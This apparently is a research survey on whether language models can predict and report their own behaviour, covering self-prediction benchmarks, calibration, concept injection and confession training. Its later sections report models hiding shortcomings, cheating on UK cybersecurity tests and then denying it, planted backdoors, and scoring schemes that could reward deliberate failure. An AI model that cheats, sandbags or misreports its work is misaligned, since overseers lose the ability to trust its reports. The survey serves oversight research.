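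A model's skill is its raw score minus the score of the simple rule based on its overall frequencies. If only 5 percent of edits change a model's answer and it always predicts "no flip", its skill is 0.95 - 0.95 = 0. If edits change another model's answer half the time and it predicts correctly in 70 percent of cases, its raw score is lower, but its skill is higher, at 0.70 - 0.50 = 0.20.

When the answer is a probability, the raw score is 1 minus the squared error. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92 percent chance that its solution to a programming problem would call one of a list of built-in functions. One of five solutions did, so the model scored 1 - (0.92 - 0.20)² = 0.48. The rule for such tasks always gives the average of the measured probabilities.

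This is a demanding comparison, because the rule starts with the correct average and the model has to work it out. A model that correctly ranks the edits by risk can still have negative skill if all its probabilities are too low. (Blandfort and Pawar's correlations ignore such errors.)

The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147, where 1 is the maximum. On flip decisions, several small and mid-sized models had higher skill than stronger models.

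### An edit that changed the answer

In one problem in the benchmark, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. Alex therefore weighs 498 pounds, and together they weigh 623. Zeng and colleagues added a remark that Alex's recorded weight in "this dataset" is 497 pounds. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in 9 of 10 trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10. When asked whether the remark would change their answer, both models said no.

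Claude Opus 4.7 also said no, correctly, since it switched to 622 in only 3 of 10 trials. All three models gave nearly the same reason, that the remark contradicted the problem and they would rely on the calculation. They seem to have worked out what a careful solver ought to do and presented that as a prediction. The prediction happened to match Claude's usual behavior but not that of the other two models.

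Claude made a similar mistake on a jigsaw problem whose correct answer is 1 hour. The prompt told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. Claude picked this instruction as the part of the prompt that most affected its answer, although it had ignored the instruction in all five trials and removing it didn't change the answer. Removing the request for an answer in hours changed the answer every time, usually to 60. The researchers selected these cases as illustrations, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

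### What reinforcement learning improved

To get enough training data, Zeng and colleagues took questions from about 100 public datasets, leaving out the four used in the benchmark. A second model proposed edits to the questions, meant either to change the first model's answer or to keep it the same. The researchers tested each edit on the first model and sent the failures back for revision.

They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring responses more likely. The model answered each question about itself 16 times. An answer earned up to 1 point for accuracy, plus half a point if a program could read its format. Training favored the answers that scored above the average for their question.

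The table gives each model's average skill before and after training on all the tasks together. The benchmark treats an unreadable answer as completely wrong, so the researchers also estimated how much of the gain in raw score came from more accurate answers and how much from more readable ones.

| Model | Skill before | Skill after | Share of raw gain due to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.007 | 0.092 | 45% |
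| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | 88% |

For Llama and GPT-OSS, more than half of the improvement came from answering in the required form. Early in training, GPT-OSS often reached its output limit while still reasoning and never gave an answer. Qwen's improvement was small and came mostly from better accuracy.

The averages also depend heavily on output prediction and edit proposal. The comparison score for these two tasks is zero, so any success counts as skill, and some successes require no self-knowledge. For example, GPT-OSS had to edit a question about how many artworks a society showed at its first annual exhibition, and it changed "first" to "second", which would change almost anybody's answer.

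On the other seven tasks, where the simple rule is a meaningful baseline, skill before training averaged -0.10 for Llama, -0.03 for GPT-OSS and -0.01 for Qwen. After training it averaged almost exactly zero for all three, so they performed about as well as a rule that uses their overall frequencies. They did better on some tasks, reaching 0.07 to 0.11 when choosing which of three edits would change their answer. But none had positive skill at flip decisions after training, and GPT-OSS fell from 0.082 to -0.027 on that task.

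### Transfer from one question to another

If training taught a model something general about itself, training on one task should help with others. With Llama it often did. Training on flip rates alone raised its skill on that task from -0.110 to -0.014, and its skill at predicting its own accuracy from -0.048 to 0.029. Training it to choose the most important part of a prompt raised its skill at choosing among edits from -0.058 to 0.148, a larger gain than it made when trained directly on choosing among edits.

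But training Llama to predict its full output made its flip decisions worse, and most kinds of single-task training changed Qwen's average very little or lowered it. Some of the transfer probably came from learning to answer in the right format, which every task rewards.

Supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, transferred much less well. Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods by training models on flip rates alone and testing them on all nine tasks:

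| Training on flip rates | Llama's average skill | Qwen's average skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | -0.007 | 0.108 |
| Supervised finetuning | -0.069 | -0.019 |
| Supervised finetuning, then reinforcement learning | -0.110 | 0.104 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.070 | 0.129 |

Supervised finetuning worked at least as well as reinforcement learning on new flip-rate questions. After supervised finetuning, Llama gave a higher probability to an edit that changed its answer than to one that didn't in about 73 percent of comparisons, compared with 70 percent after reinforcement learning. The supervised model's average fell because it produced gibberish when the questions took another form. This failure is therefore better evidence of how narrowly the model had learned to respond than of what it knew about itself.

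The researchers also tried six kinds of example answer. The kind that worked best had Llama write out its response to each prompt before giving a probability. Examples with a causal explanation written by another model worked worse than examples with no reasoning. This fits the idea that models predict themselves by simulating what they would do, although writing out the response first was only about 2 percentage points better than giving a probability alone.

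### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Supervised finetuning had produced larger gains in earlier experiments limited to one kind of question. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can report how much each consideration counts in its decisions. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character compared two options on five attributes, each with a random weight between -100 and 100.

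Suppose Macbeth is choosing between two condos that differ only in natural light and floor area, and he gives light a weight of 60 and area a weight of -30. The first condo scores 0.8 for light and 0.5 for area, so its total is 60 × 0.8 - 30 × 0.5 = 33. The second scores 0.5 and 0.1, which gives a total of 27, so he chooses the first.

The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were applying, which closely followed the invented ones. Then, in new conversations that didn't include those choices, they asked the models for the weights.

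For GPT-4o, the reported weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights the model used, and for GPT-4o-mini at 0.50. Common sense about condos could not explain this, because the weights were random. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and -0.01.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result the researchers know of for people describing their own choices is about 0.80. Reports also improved for 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

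This last result matters most in practice, since developers usually want to know about preferences that nobody intended. It is also the easiest to explain without self-knowledge. The models were guessing which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, and another model with similar common sense might have described their weights equally well. Plunkett and colleagues point out that learning the random preferences may also have taught the models to describe them without introspection, and they do not claim that the models introspect.

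### Explaining internal computations

Li and colleagues trained models to predict the results of experiments on a network's inputs and internal workings. In one experiment, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and ran Qwen3-8B with and without it. The trained model had to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, and to what.

Another experiment changed the computation itself. A model given "Paris is the capital of" continues with "France". The researchers replaced some of its internal activations with those it had produced for "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed, for instance to "Italy". They then gave the explaining model the prompt and the substituted activations, and asked what had happened. The table shows how often each model's whole explanation was correct:

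| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6 percent of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although removing it would have done so in about half. Training gave it an ability it had not shown before.

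The ability was narrow. When Zeng and colleagues tested two models that Li's team had trained on hints, both had skill scores below -0.37. But it can still save work. With 0.8 percent of the training data, Llama reached 71 to 89 percent of its final performance at describing its own internal features, depending on the measure. Qwen reached 24 to 66 percent when describing the same features. Researchers could therefore label a small sample of features by slower methods and have the model describe the rest.

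### When a stronger outsider predicts better

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama on flip rates and had each predict both models' behavior. Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama itself did. Qwen's lead over Llama in explaining Qwen may therefore come from being better at such tasks rather than from privileged access.

General ability does not always determine which model predicts better. When the researchers paired Qwen with GPT-OSS, each model predicted its own behavior better than the other did. On Qwen's behavior, Qwen had a skill of 0.129 and GPT-OSS had 0.067. On GPT-OSS's behavior, GPT-OSS had 0.125 and Qwen had 0.085.

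Plausibly, models have a modest advantage in predicting themselves, but a large enough difference in ability can hide it. The size of the advantage may also depend on the task. Li and colleagues used one kind of edit and looked only at the model's next word, which a model can compute directly. The flip-rate questions cover many kinds of edit, and the model often reasons at length before it answers. Someone who only wants an accurate forecast might consider asking a more capable model.

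### Whether the labels stay true

Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record can make that record out of date. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by training their explaining model to describe the original network, which stays fixed, so strictly speaking the model explains itself as it was before that training.

Zeng and colleagues also took most of their labels from the original model. They expected the labels to remain roughly right because they trained only a small set of added weights. When they used reinforcement learning on flip rates, every schedule they tried for updating the labels during training made the forecasts worse, possibly because the changing labels disrupted learning.

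The benchmark provides stronger evidence, because the researchers ran each model again after training to find the correct answers. The gains in skill therefore apply to the trained models, so the old labels were good enough to learn from. Those labels can't have been perfect, since training also affected other behavior. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen's accuracy fell from 74.3 to 69.7 percent and GPT-OSS's from 73.6 to 68.5 percent, while Llama's rose by 2.6 points.

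### How much the reports helped users

Zeng and colleagues tested whether self-reports help people look for dangerous behavior in models. They used Petri, a framework in which an auditing model tries to provoke another model, the target, into misconduct. Before each of 100 scenarios, the target described what it might miss and what kind of pressure could make it do something wrong. The auditor read this description before planning its approach, and the target had no memory of writing it.

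For Llama and Qwen, the auditor provoked somewhat worse behavior when it had the reports, and the difference was larger after self-modeling training. For GPT-OSS, training made the model behave worse even without a report, so on average the reports made less difference. Most of the effects were small enough to be chance, and Zeng and colleagues do not claim a clear benefit. (Any real benefit would also be available to attackers.)

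The reports did not become much more accurate either. In scenarios the researchers could check, untrained models predicted a failure that then occurred in 52 to 56 percent of cases. After training on all the tasks, the models did so in 55 to 61 percent of cases, with margins of error of about 10 points.

The researchers also gave self-reports to a model that was revising another model's instructions, and again found small benefits that depended on the setting. They recommend treating a report as a suggestion about what to test. For example, an auditor could ask the model which part of a prompt caused a failure, remove the part it names, and run the model again.

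## Experiments on calibration and planning

An agent can also use predictions about itself, most directly when deciding whether to take on a task. Suppose success scores 1 point, failure scores -3 and declining scores 0. An attempt with probability p of success scores p - 3(1 - p) = 4p - 3 on average, so the agent should attempt only tasks where p is above 75 percent. An agent that believes its chance is 90 percent when it is really 60 percent expects to gain 0.6 points per attempt but loses 0.6 on average.

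Better calibration would stop the losses, but it might not earn the agent anything. Suppose the agent would succeed at 60 of 100 tasks. If it gives each task a 60 percent chance, it is perfectly calibrated, but it declines everything and earns 0. If it could identify those 60 tasks in advance, it would earn 60. Researchers call this ability discrimination and often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Forecasts unrelated to the outcome score 0.5, and perfect discrimination scores 1.

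Discrimination without calibration can also lead to losses. An agent that assigns a 99 percent chance of success to the tasks it will complete and 91 percent to the others has an AUROC of 1, but it attempts all 100 tasks and loses 60.

### Asking models what they know

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that the answer was correct, with encouraging results. They also trained models to estimate the probability that they knew an answer before proposing one, much like the self-accuracy task that Zeng and colleagues later used. This skill partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the models struggled with calibration on them.

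A model's claims about what it knows can also conflict with how it answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but claimed ignorance when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, the model admitted ignorance when asked directly but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. A finetuned version behaved consistently in both cases, though these examples were chosen as illustrations.

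### Tests that ignore what a model says

Ackerman (2026) avoids using such statements in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. Psychologists sometimes let an animal skip trials to see whether it skips the ones it would have got wrong. Ackerman's Delegate Game gives a language model a similar choice. The model first sees how a simulated teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers. If the teammate is right 60 percent of the time, the model should pass whenever its own chance of being right is below 60 percent.

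Ackerman had recorded how 17 models answered the same questions outside the game, so he could check whether they kept the ones they could answer. Because a model might do this just by noticing which questions look hard, he controlled statistically for features such as topic, length and, for science questions, how difficult people had rated them. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

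Many models were still more likely than chance would explain to keep the questions they could answer, but the effect was small. The correlation between being right outside the game and choosing to answer never exceeded 0.3, so it accounted for at most about 9 percent of the variation left after the controls. Few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better.

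Whether a model answers correctly is an imperfect measure of its confidence, since a model can be confidently wrong. Some models also report the probabilities they gave to each multiple-choice option. Ackerman measured uncertainty by the spread of these probabilities, and its correlation with the models' decisions reached nearly 0.5. The models may therefore have some internal signal of confidence that they use only partly. They also relied heavily on how hard a question looked.

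Some models almost never passed a question on, even to a teammate that had been right every time. Ackerman suspects that later stages of training made them reluctant to defer, and that this may explain GPT-5's weak results. Such a model could know that it is likely to get a question wrong and still try to answer it.

In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, without seeing that answer, and has to choose a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so Ackerman compared this with a neutral version in which the earlier answer had been lost. If a model changes 20 percent of its answers in the neutral version and 40 percent in the game, it has improved by 20 of a possible 80 percentage points, or a quarter.

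A model could also change its answer by picking at random or behaving more erratically. But a model that avoids its own first choice should tend to give its second choice, without its probabilities becoming more spread out. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed these checks on both sets of questions. The models that did well in this game were often not the ones that did well at delegating, so anticipating an answer and judging its reliability appear to be separate skills.

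Ackerman acknowledges that he could not remove every outward sign of difficulty, or rule out that training had taught the models general facts about what they can do. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) also considers it unclear whether models have genuine metacognition (the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking) or only repeat memorized patterns. An agent choosing tasks can do well with either, as long as the memorized patterns fit the tasks it encounters.

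### Contracts with a penalty for failure

Small errors in an agent's estimate of its own reliability matter more in longer tasks. An agent that believes it gets each step right 99 percent of the time estimates an 82 percent chance of completing 20 steps in a row, so it should attempt the task at the stakes above. If its real accuracy is 97 percent per step, its chance is only 54 percent.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first tested models on 1,140 separate programming tasks. All the models overestimated how many they would solve, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. The researchers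 chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

At these stakes, a contract is worth accepting if the chance of success is above 50 percent. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high. This suggests that the main problem is the self-model, although a model asked for a probability and a decision together may adjust one to match the other.

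GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures and kept earning about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut back until it accepted about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Its discrimination did not improve, so the gain came mostly from accepting less work, which can only help an agent that already has some discrimination. For example, an agent that accepts 50 of 100 contracts at random wins 25, loses 25 and breaks even, but if it can solve 32 of the 50, it earns $14. Sonnet 3.5 therefore had useful information about which tasks it would fail before it cut back, but made little use of it.

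The model's stated probabilities fell much less than the number of contracts it accepted. It was still overconfident, but its caution about losses compensated for this.

### Forecasts during longer tasks

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for a new forecast after every action in 500 software repair tasks, with up to 70 actions per task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about a task. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

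Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found larger errors in estimates of success on 100 harder repairs. One copy of a model did the work, and another estimated the chance of success, either beforehand from the task and existing code or afterward from the proposed repair. The estimating copy could read files but not run tests.

| Model | Average forecast after the work | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
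|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

If each success earned 1 point and each failure lost 3, Gemini's average forecast would imply a gain of 0.08 points per task, but attempting every task would lose 2.12 points per task.

Seeing the finished repair did not improve the forecasts and may have made them slightly worse, though the differences are small enough to be chance. In one case, the forecaster first gave a 45 percent chance of success because the repair depended on the exact name of a setting, which it could not look up. After reading a plausible repair, it raised its estimate to 82 percent, but the repair failed.

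The forecasts fell when the models judged work still in progress. Claude's average went from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters. The forecasts fell about as much for repairs that succeeded as for those that failed, so the decline does not show that a model was recognizing when it was in trouble. The average must have matched the true success rate of 27 percent at some point during the decline, but even then the forecasts would have been of little use for deciding which repairs to abandon.

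The researchers also told the forecaster to look for bugs before estimating. This reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's forecasts fell equally for good and bad repairs. A simple statistical correction to its original forecasts reduced the error much further, to 0.01. Claude's and Gemini's forecasts fell more for bad repairs, which suggests that the search found real faults, but again the difference could be due to chance.

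Newer models complete more of these tasks, which could make them look better calibrated without any gain in self-knowledge. A model that always estimates its chance of success at 77 percent becomes well calibrated once it succeeds 77 percent of the time.

### Training an agent to foresee failure

Models can learn to make better forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to state, with each action, its confidence that the whole task would succeed. The tasks were simulated household chores, text adventure games and online shopping. The reward for each forecast was 1 minus its squared error, the same score Zeng and colleagues used for probabilities.

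As with Ana's forecasts about the gym, this kind of scoring favors predictable behavior, so it could teach an agent to fail on purpose. An agent that honestly reports its chance of success, p, earns 1 - p(1 - p) on average for the forecast, while one that predicts 0 and deliberately fails earns 1. However, when Hathidara trained the agent on live tasks, it also earned 1 for succeeding. Ignoring some smaller terms in the reward, trying then earns 1 + p² on average in total and deliberate failure still earns 1, so trying is better whenever success is possible. The agent's success rate did not fall in these experiments.

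On the household tasks, the average calibration error dropped from 0.42 to below 0.12. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, discrimination improved in all three settings:

| Setting | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | AUROC from step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| Text games | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| Online shopping | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

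The last column comes from a formula that doesn't use the agent's stated confidence. It works because an attempt that has gone on for many steps is more likely to be failing, and it beat the trained agent on two of the three settings. After Hathidara statistically removed the formula's two clues, the agent's confidence still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so the agent had learned more than how long it had been working.

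The agent mostly learned which tasks were too hard for it, and it could often recognize them at the first step. It was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Recognizing hard tasks is enough for deciding whether to accept a task, but less useful for deciding whether to abandon an attempt and start again.

### Why models guess

A simpler way to decline is to say "I don't know". Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them 3,000 factual questions and looks at the ones each model fails to answer correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published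 in November:

| Model | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, it would get about 5 wrong and decline 37. If each correct answer gained 1 point and each wrong answer lost 3, it would score about 44. A model that knew just as much but guessed on half of the questions it didn't know would get 21 wrong and score -5.

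High rates of guessing might mean that models can't tell when they don't know an answer, but they may also reflect how developers and testers reward answers. On a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, and declining is worth 0. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge would guess every time. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, the same guess would lose 2.6 points on average, and the model would decline. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it introduced its test that grading without a penalty encourages models and their developers to attempt every question.

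The firm's overall index of model ability now weights accuracy on these questions at 10 percent and avoiding guesses at 5 percent. With Carbon's scores, guessing correctly on one more question in a hundred would add about 0.09 points to the index, and guessing wrongly would subtract about 0.12. Guessing would raise the index on average only if the chance of being right were above roughly 58 percent.

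Guessing rates can change much faster than knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest rise in accuracy. The firm revised the questions in October, so these figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table. The drop could come from better self-knowledge or just from a greater willingness to decline. To separate the two, researchers could vary the stated penalty for a wrong answer and see whether a model first gives up the guesses least likely to be right.

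### A network that experiments on itself

None of these studies isolates what a self-model contributes to a decision. Doing so requires comparing an agent's choices when it uses its self-model with its choices when it ignores it. Tomaszewski (2026) made this comparison in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, using small artificial networks whose structure he had designed.

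Each network disabled some of its own parts, alone or in pairs, and recorded how its performance changed. It then trained a self-model on these results to predict the effects of changes it had not tried. Pairs matter because two parts may be able to do the same job. Performance then drops sharply only when both are disabled, so testing parts one at a time would miss the effect.

More experiments made the self-model more accurate. When the number of pairs tested rose from 4 to 56, the average error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The self-model learned to recognize parts that were essential, interchangeable or replaceable, but not parts that were useful only in combination.

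The network then had to choose a change to its own structure. Tomaszewski measured its regret, meaning how far its choice fell short of the best one, on a standardized scale. Regret was 0.3826 when the network ignored the self-model and chose at random, and 0.2614 when it used the self-model, a reduction of 32 percent. Because nothing else differed, this is good evidence that the self-model improved the decisions.

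Random choice is a weak baseline, however, and the self-model was not significantly better than a simpler policy that relied directly on remembered results. Its advantage was mainly in decisions about interchangeable parts, where removing one part at a time gives misleading results. In a larger test on an image-recognition network, a related method did no better at repairing damage than trying out repairs directly with the same amount of computation. Self-AIXI gained by replacing search with self-prediction, but here the search took so little computation that replacing it saved nothing.

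### When a forecast is worth its cost

A forecast is worth producing only if its benefit to decisions outweighs the resources it uses. Suppose again that an agent would succeed at 60 of 100 tasks, with a payoff of 1 for success and -3 for failure. It runs a check that approves half the tasks it would complete and a tenth of those it would fail. It attempts the 34 approved tasks, succeeding at 30 and failing at 4, for a total payoff of 18. Without the check, it would do best to decline every task, for a payoff of 0, so the check is worth 0.18 per task.

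In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary review of a finished repair cost $0.23, and a search for bugs cost $0.52. Either would cost more than the $0.18 it gains if success is worth $1, but far less than the $18 it gains if success is worth $100.

The check in this example has an AUROC of 0.70, while the best of those that Kaddour and colleagues tested reached 0.64. A check with an AUROC of 0.60 might approve half of the good tasks and 30% of the bad ones. The agent would then succeed 30 times and fail 12 times, for a total of -6, so it would do better to ignore the check even if running it used no resources.

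Some forecasts require little extra computation or data. Hathidara's agent adds one number to each action, and its training used outcomes that ordinary training already produces. Before that training, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next words, which required no extra computation, predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After training, stated confidence was the better predictor, so a developer who relied on the uncertainty measure would have to test it again after every update.

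Forecasting success on a task can amount to doing the task. Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning in their single-task experiments because a model that reasoned first could solve the whole problem before stating its chances. If failure is harmless and easy to detect, as when a programming agent can run tests on a separate copy of the code, the agent may do better to skip the forecast and try. A forecast is more useful when the agent can't safely try first, as with deleting the only copy of a database or sending a payment.

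## Self-reports, honesty and oversight

An agent that is about to delete a database or send a payment can tell its overseers what it expects to do, which gives them a chance to stop it. Such a self-report is useful only if the system knows what it will do and is disposed to say so, and if the overseers can check the report.

An agent's self-reports are useful because its overseers can usually check only a little of its work. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 tasks and broken a rule in 20 of them, and its overseers have time to inspect 10. If they choose at random, they will find 0.2 violations on average. If the agent admits to 15 of the 20 violations and wrongly accuses itself in 15 other cases, inspecting 10 of those 30 tasks at random will find 5 on average. The overseers will also learn that about half of the agent's admissions are true. To learn anything about the violations it left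 out, they would have to inspect some tasks it did not mention.

Better self-knowledge affects only the first condition directly, and it can make failures of the other two worse:

| Failure | Missing condition | Effect of better self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The system is unaware of a habit | Knowledge | Can cure it |
| It describes how a good assistant would act | Knowledge | Helps if the system uses what it knows |
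| It knows about a habit and doesn't mention it | Disposition | No help |
| It gives a false account that fits the records | Disposition and checking | Can make it worse |
| It behaves well only when it expects a check | Checking | Can make it worse |

The first three failures can look the same from the outside. For example, the models that described themselves more favorably than AI agents in general might belong in the second row or the third.

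### Reports of planted internal states

To test whether a system knows about its own internal states, a researcher needs to know the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic arranged this by planting the states himself, a technique called concept injection. One of his examples used text in capital letters:

1. Record the model's activations while it reads a prompt in capitals.
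2. Subtract the activations it produces for a control prompt. The difference is a pattern that represents capitals.
3. Tell the model that somebody may have injected a "thought" into its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
4. Add the pattern to its activations while it answers. In control trials, add nothing.

Claude Opus 4.1 reported noticing an injected thought, which it connected with loudness or shouting. It reported this before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

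The wording of the question affects what a model's answer shows. If researchers push a model toward the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" only because that word has become likely. To answer correctly that it notices something unexpected, the model has to register the state in some way before naming it. Lindsey treats such answers as only indirect evidence of this step, since he did not locate an internal record of the state.

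When a researcher injected a concept into Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at the best location in the network and the best strength, the models detected and named it about 20 percent of the time. In 100 control trials, none of Anthropic's production models reported an injected thought when there was none.

At these rates, a denial is much weaker evidence than an admission. If researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and the model denies noticing anything in every control trial and in 80 percent of injection trials, a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 to 44 percent. An admission makes an injection almost certain, at least in the laboratory. However, a model with a false-alarm rate of 3 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing no false alarms in 100 control trials. If it had that rate and only one state in a thousand were abnormal, more than 99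 percent of its admissions would be false. Overseers looking for rare states therefore need far more than 100 control trials.

Researchers can verify only whether the model detected the injected thought and whether it named the thought correctly. The model may have made up its description of the thought as "overly intense".

In another experiment, on intentions, Lindsey placed the word "bread" in the model's response, where it did not belong, and then asked the model about it. The model reported that the word was an accident. When he also injected a representation of bread into the activations from before that response, the model reported that it had chosen the word. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended on the model's earlier internal state. But the second answer was wrong, because Lindsey had chosen the word. A model that reports its internal state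 correctly can still mislead its overseers if something has altered that state.

The experiments also give some evidence that a model's willingness to answer is separate from what it knows. Several older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. Variants that Anthropic had trained from the same base models to avoid refusals did better, so part of what looked like ignorance was unwillingness to answer. Lindsey still reports that models usually fail to detect foreign patterns in their activations.

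### Reports of trained habits

Developers are more likely to ask a model about its habits than about its momentary states. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao, Soto and colleagues finetuned some models on risky economic choices and others on computer code with security flaws. The training examples never described either habit. Afterward, the models trained on risky choices described themselves as risk-taking, and a model trained on the flawed code wrote, "The code I write is insecure."

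The researchers also gave some models a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. These models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent, but by default they could not output the trigger.

None of this requires introspection in the strong sense. Training on risky choices may strengthen something general, such as an association between the model and boldness, which then affects both its choices and its description of itself. An outsider who had read the training data could also have described the habit. The backdoor result is still valuable for oversight. Ordinary testing finds a backdoor only if a tester happens to use the trigger, so the model's self-report may be the only warning for a developer who has bought data from an unreliable source.

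These models did much better than the ones that Blandfort and Pawar asked about their natural rates of behavior, probably partly because the questions were different. A habit that training has reinforced in many examples is easier to summarize than the rate at which a model abandons correct answers about law.

Answers to specific questions also predict a model's behavior better than answers to general ones. Researchers gave 11 frontier models one questionnaire about broad personality traits and another about their intention to do a particular thing, then compared the answers with the models' behavior on four tasks. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions predicted behavior about as well as they do in people, but personality traits did not. In separate conversations, the self-reports still predicted behavior shaped by training, such as implicit bias,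 but not sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which depends heavily on the immediate prompt. Assigning a model a persona made its self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make its behavior match them.

When a model does what it said it would do earlier in the same conversation, the match is hard to interpret as self-knowledge. The model can read its earlier statement and may act to match it, in which case the report is accurate partly because someone asked for it. Such reports might help an overseer who wants to influence the model, but they are less useful for finding out what it would have done if nobody had asked.

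### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to train a model to report honestly on its own behavior. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues had a model answer a request and then write a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. A judge scored this confession only for honesty, and the score did not affect the reward for the original answer.

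Separating the reward for a confession from the reward for the answer can determine whether training favors honesty. Suppose a model has taken a forbidden shortcut. Its answer earns 1 point, and its confession earns another if the judge considers it honest. Without the model's help, the judge detects the shortcut 40 percent of the time. If the two rewards are separate, the confession earns 1 point for admitting the shortcut and an average of 0.6 for denying it, so training favors admission. If the model also loses the point for its answer whenever the shortcut is admitted or detected, admitting it earns 1 point in total. Denying it earns 2 points with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.2, so training favors denial.

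The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess shortcomings in its answers. When the model had lied or left out shortcomings in an answer, it often admitted this in its confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

Separating the rewards removes the penalty for honesty but still relies on the judge. If the judge can never detect a kind of misconduct, denying it gets the same reward as admitting it, so training gives the model no incentive to admit it. The judge may even mark a true confession as false. The method also can't make a model report an error it hasn't detected. It should therefore work best on misconduct that the model can easily detect and the judge can detect at least some of the time.

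Models still often fail to admit misconduct when asked. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it. A model may not have classified its shortcut as cheating, so not every denial is evidence of dishonesty. But the denials do make asking a model, without any other check, a poor way to detect cheating.

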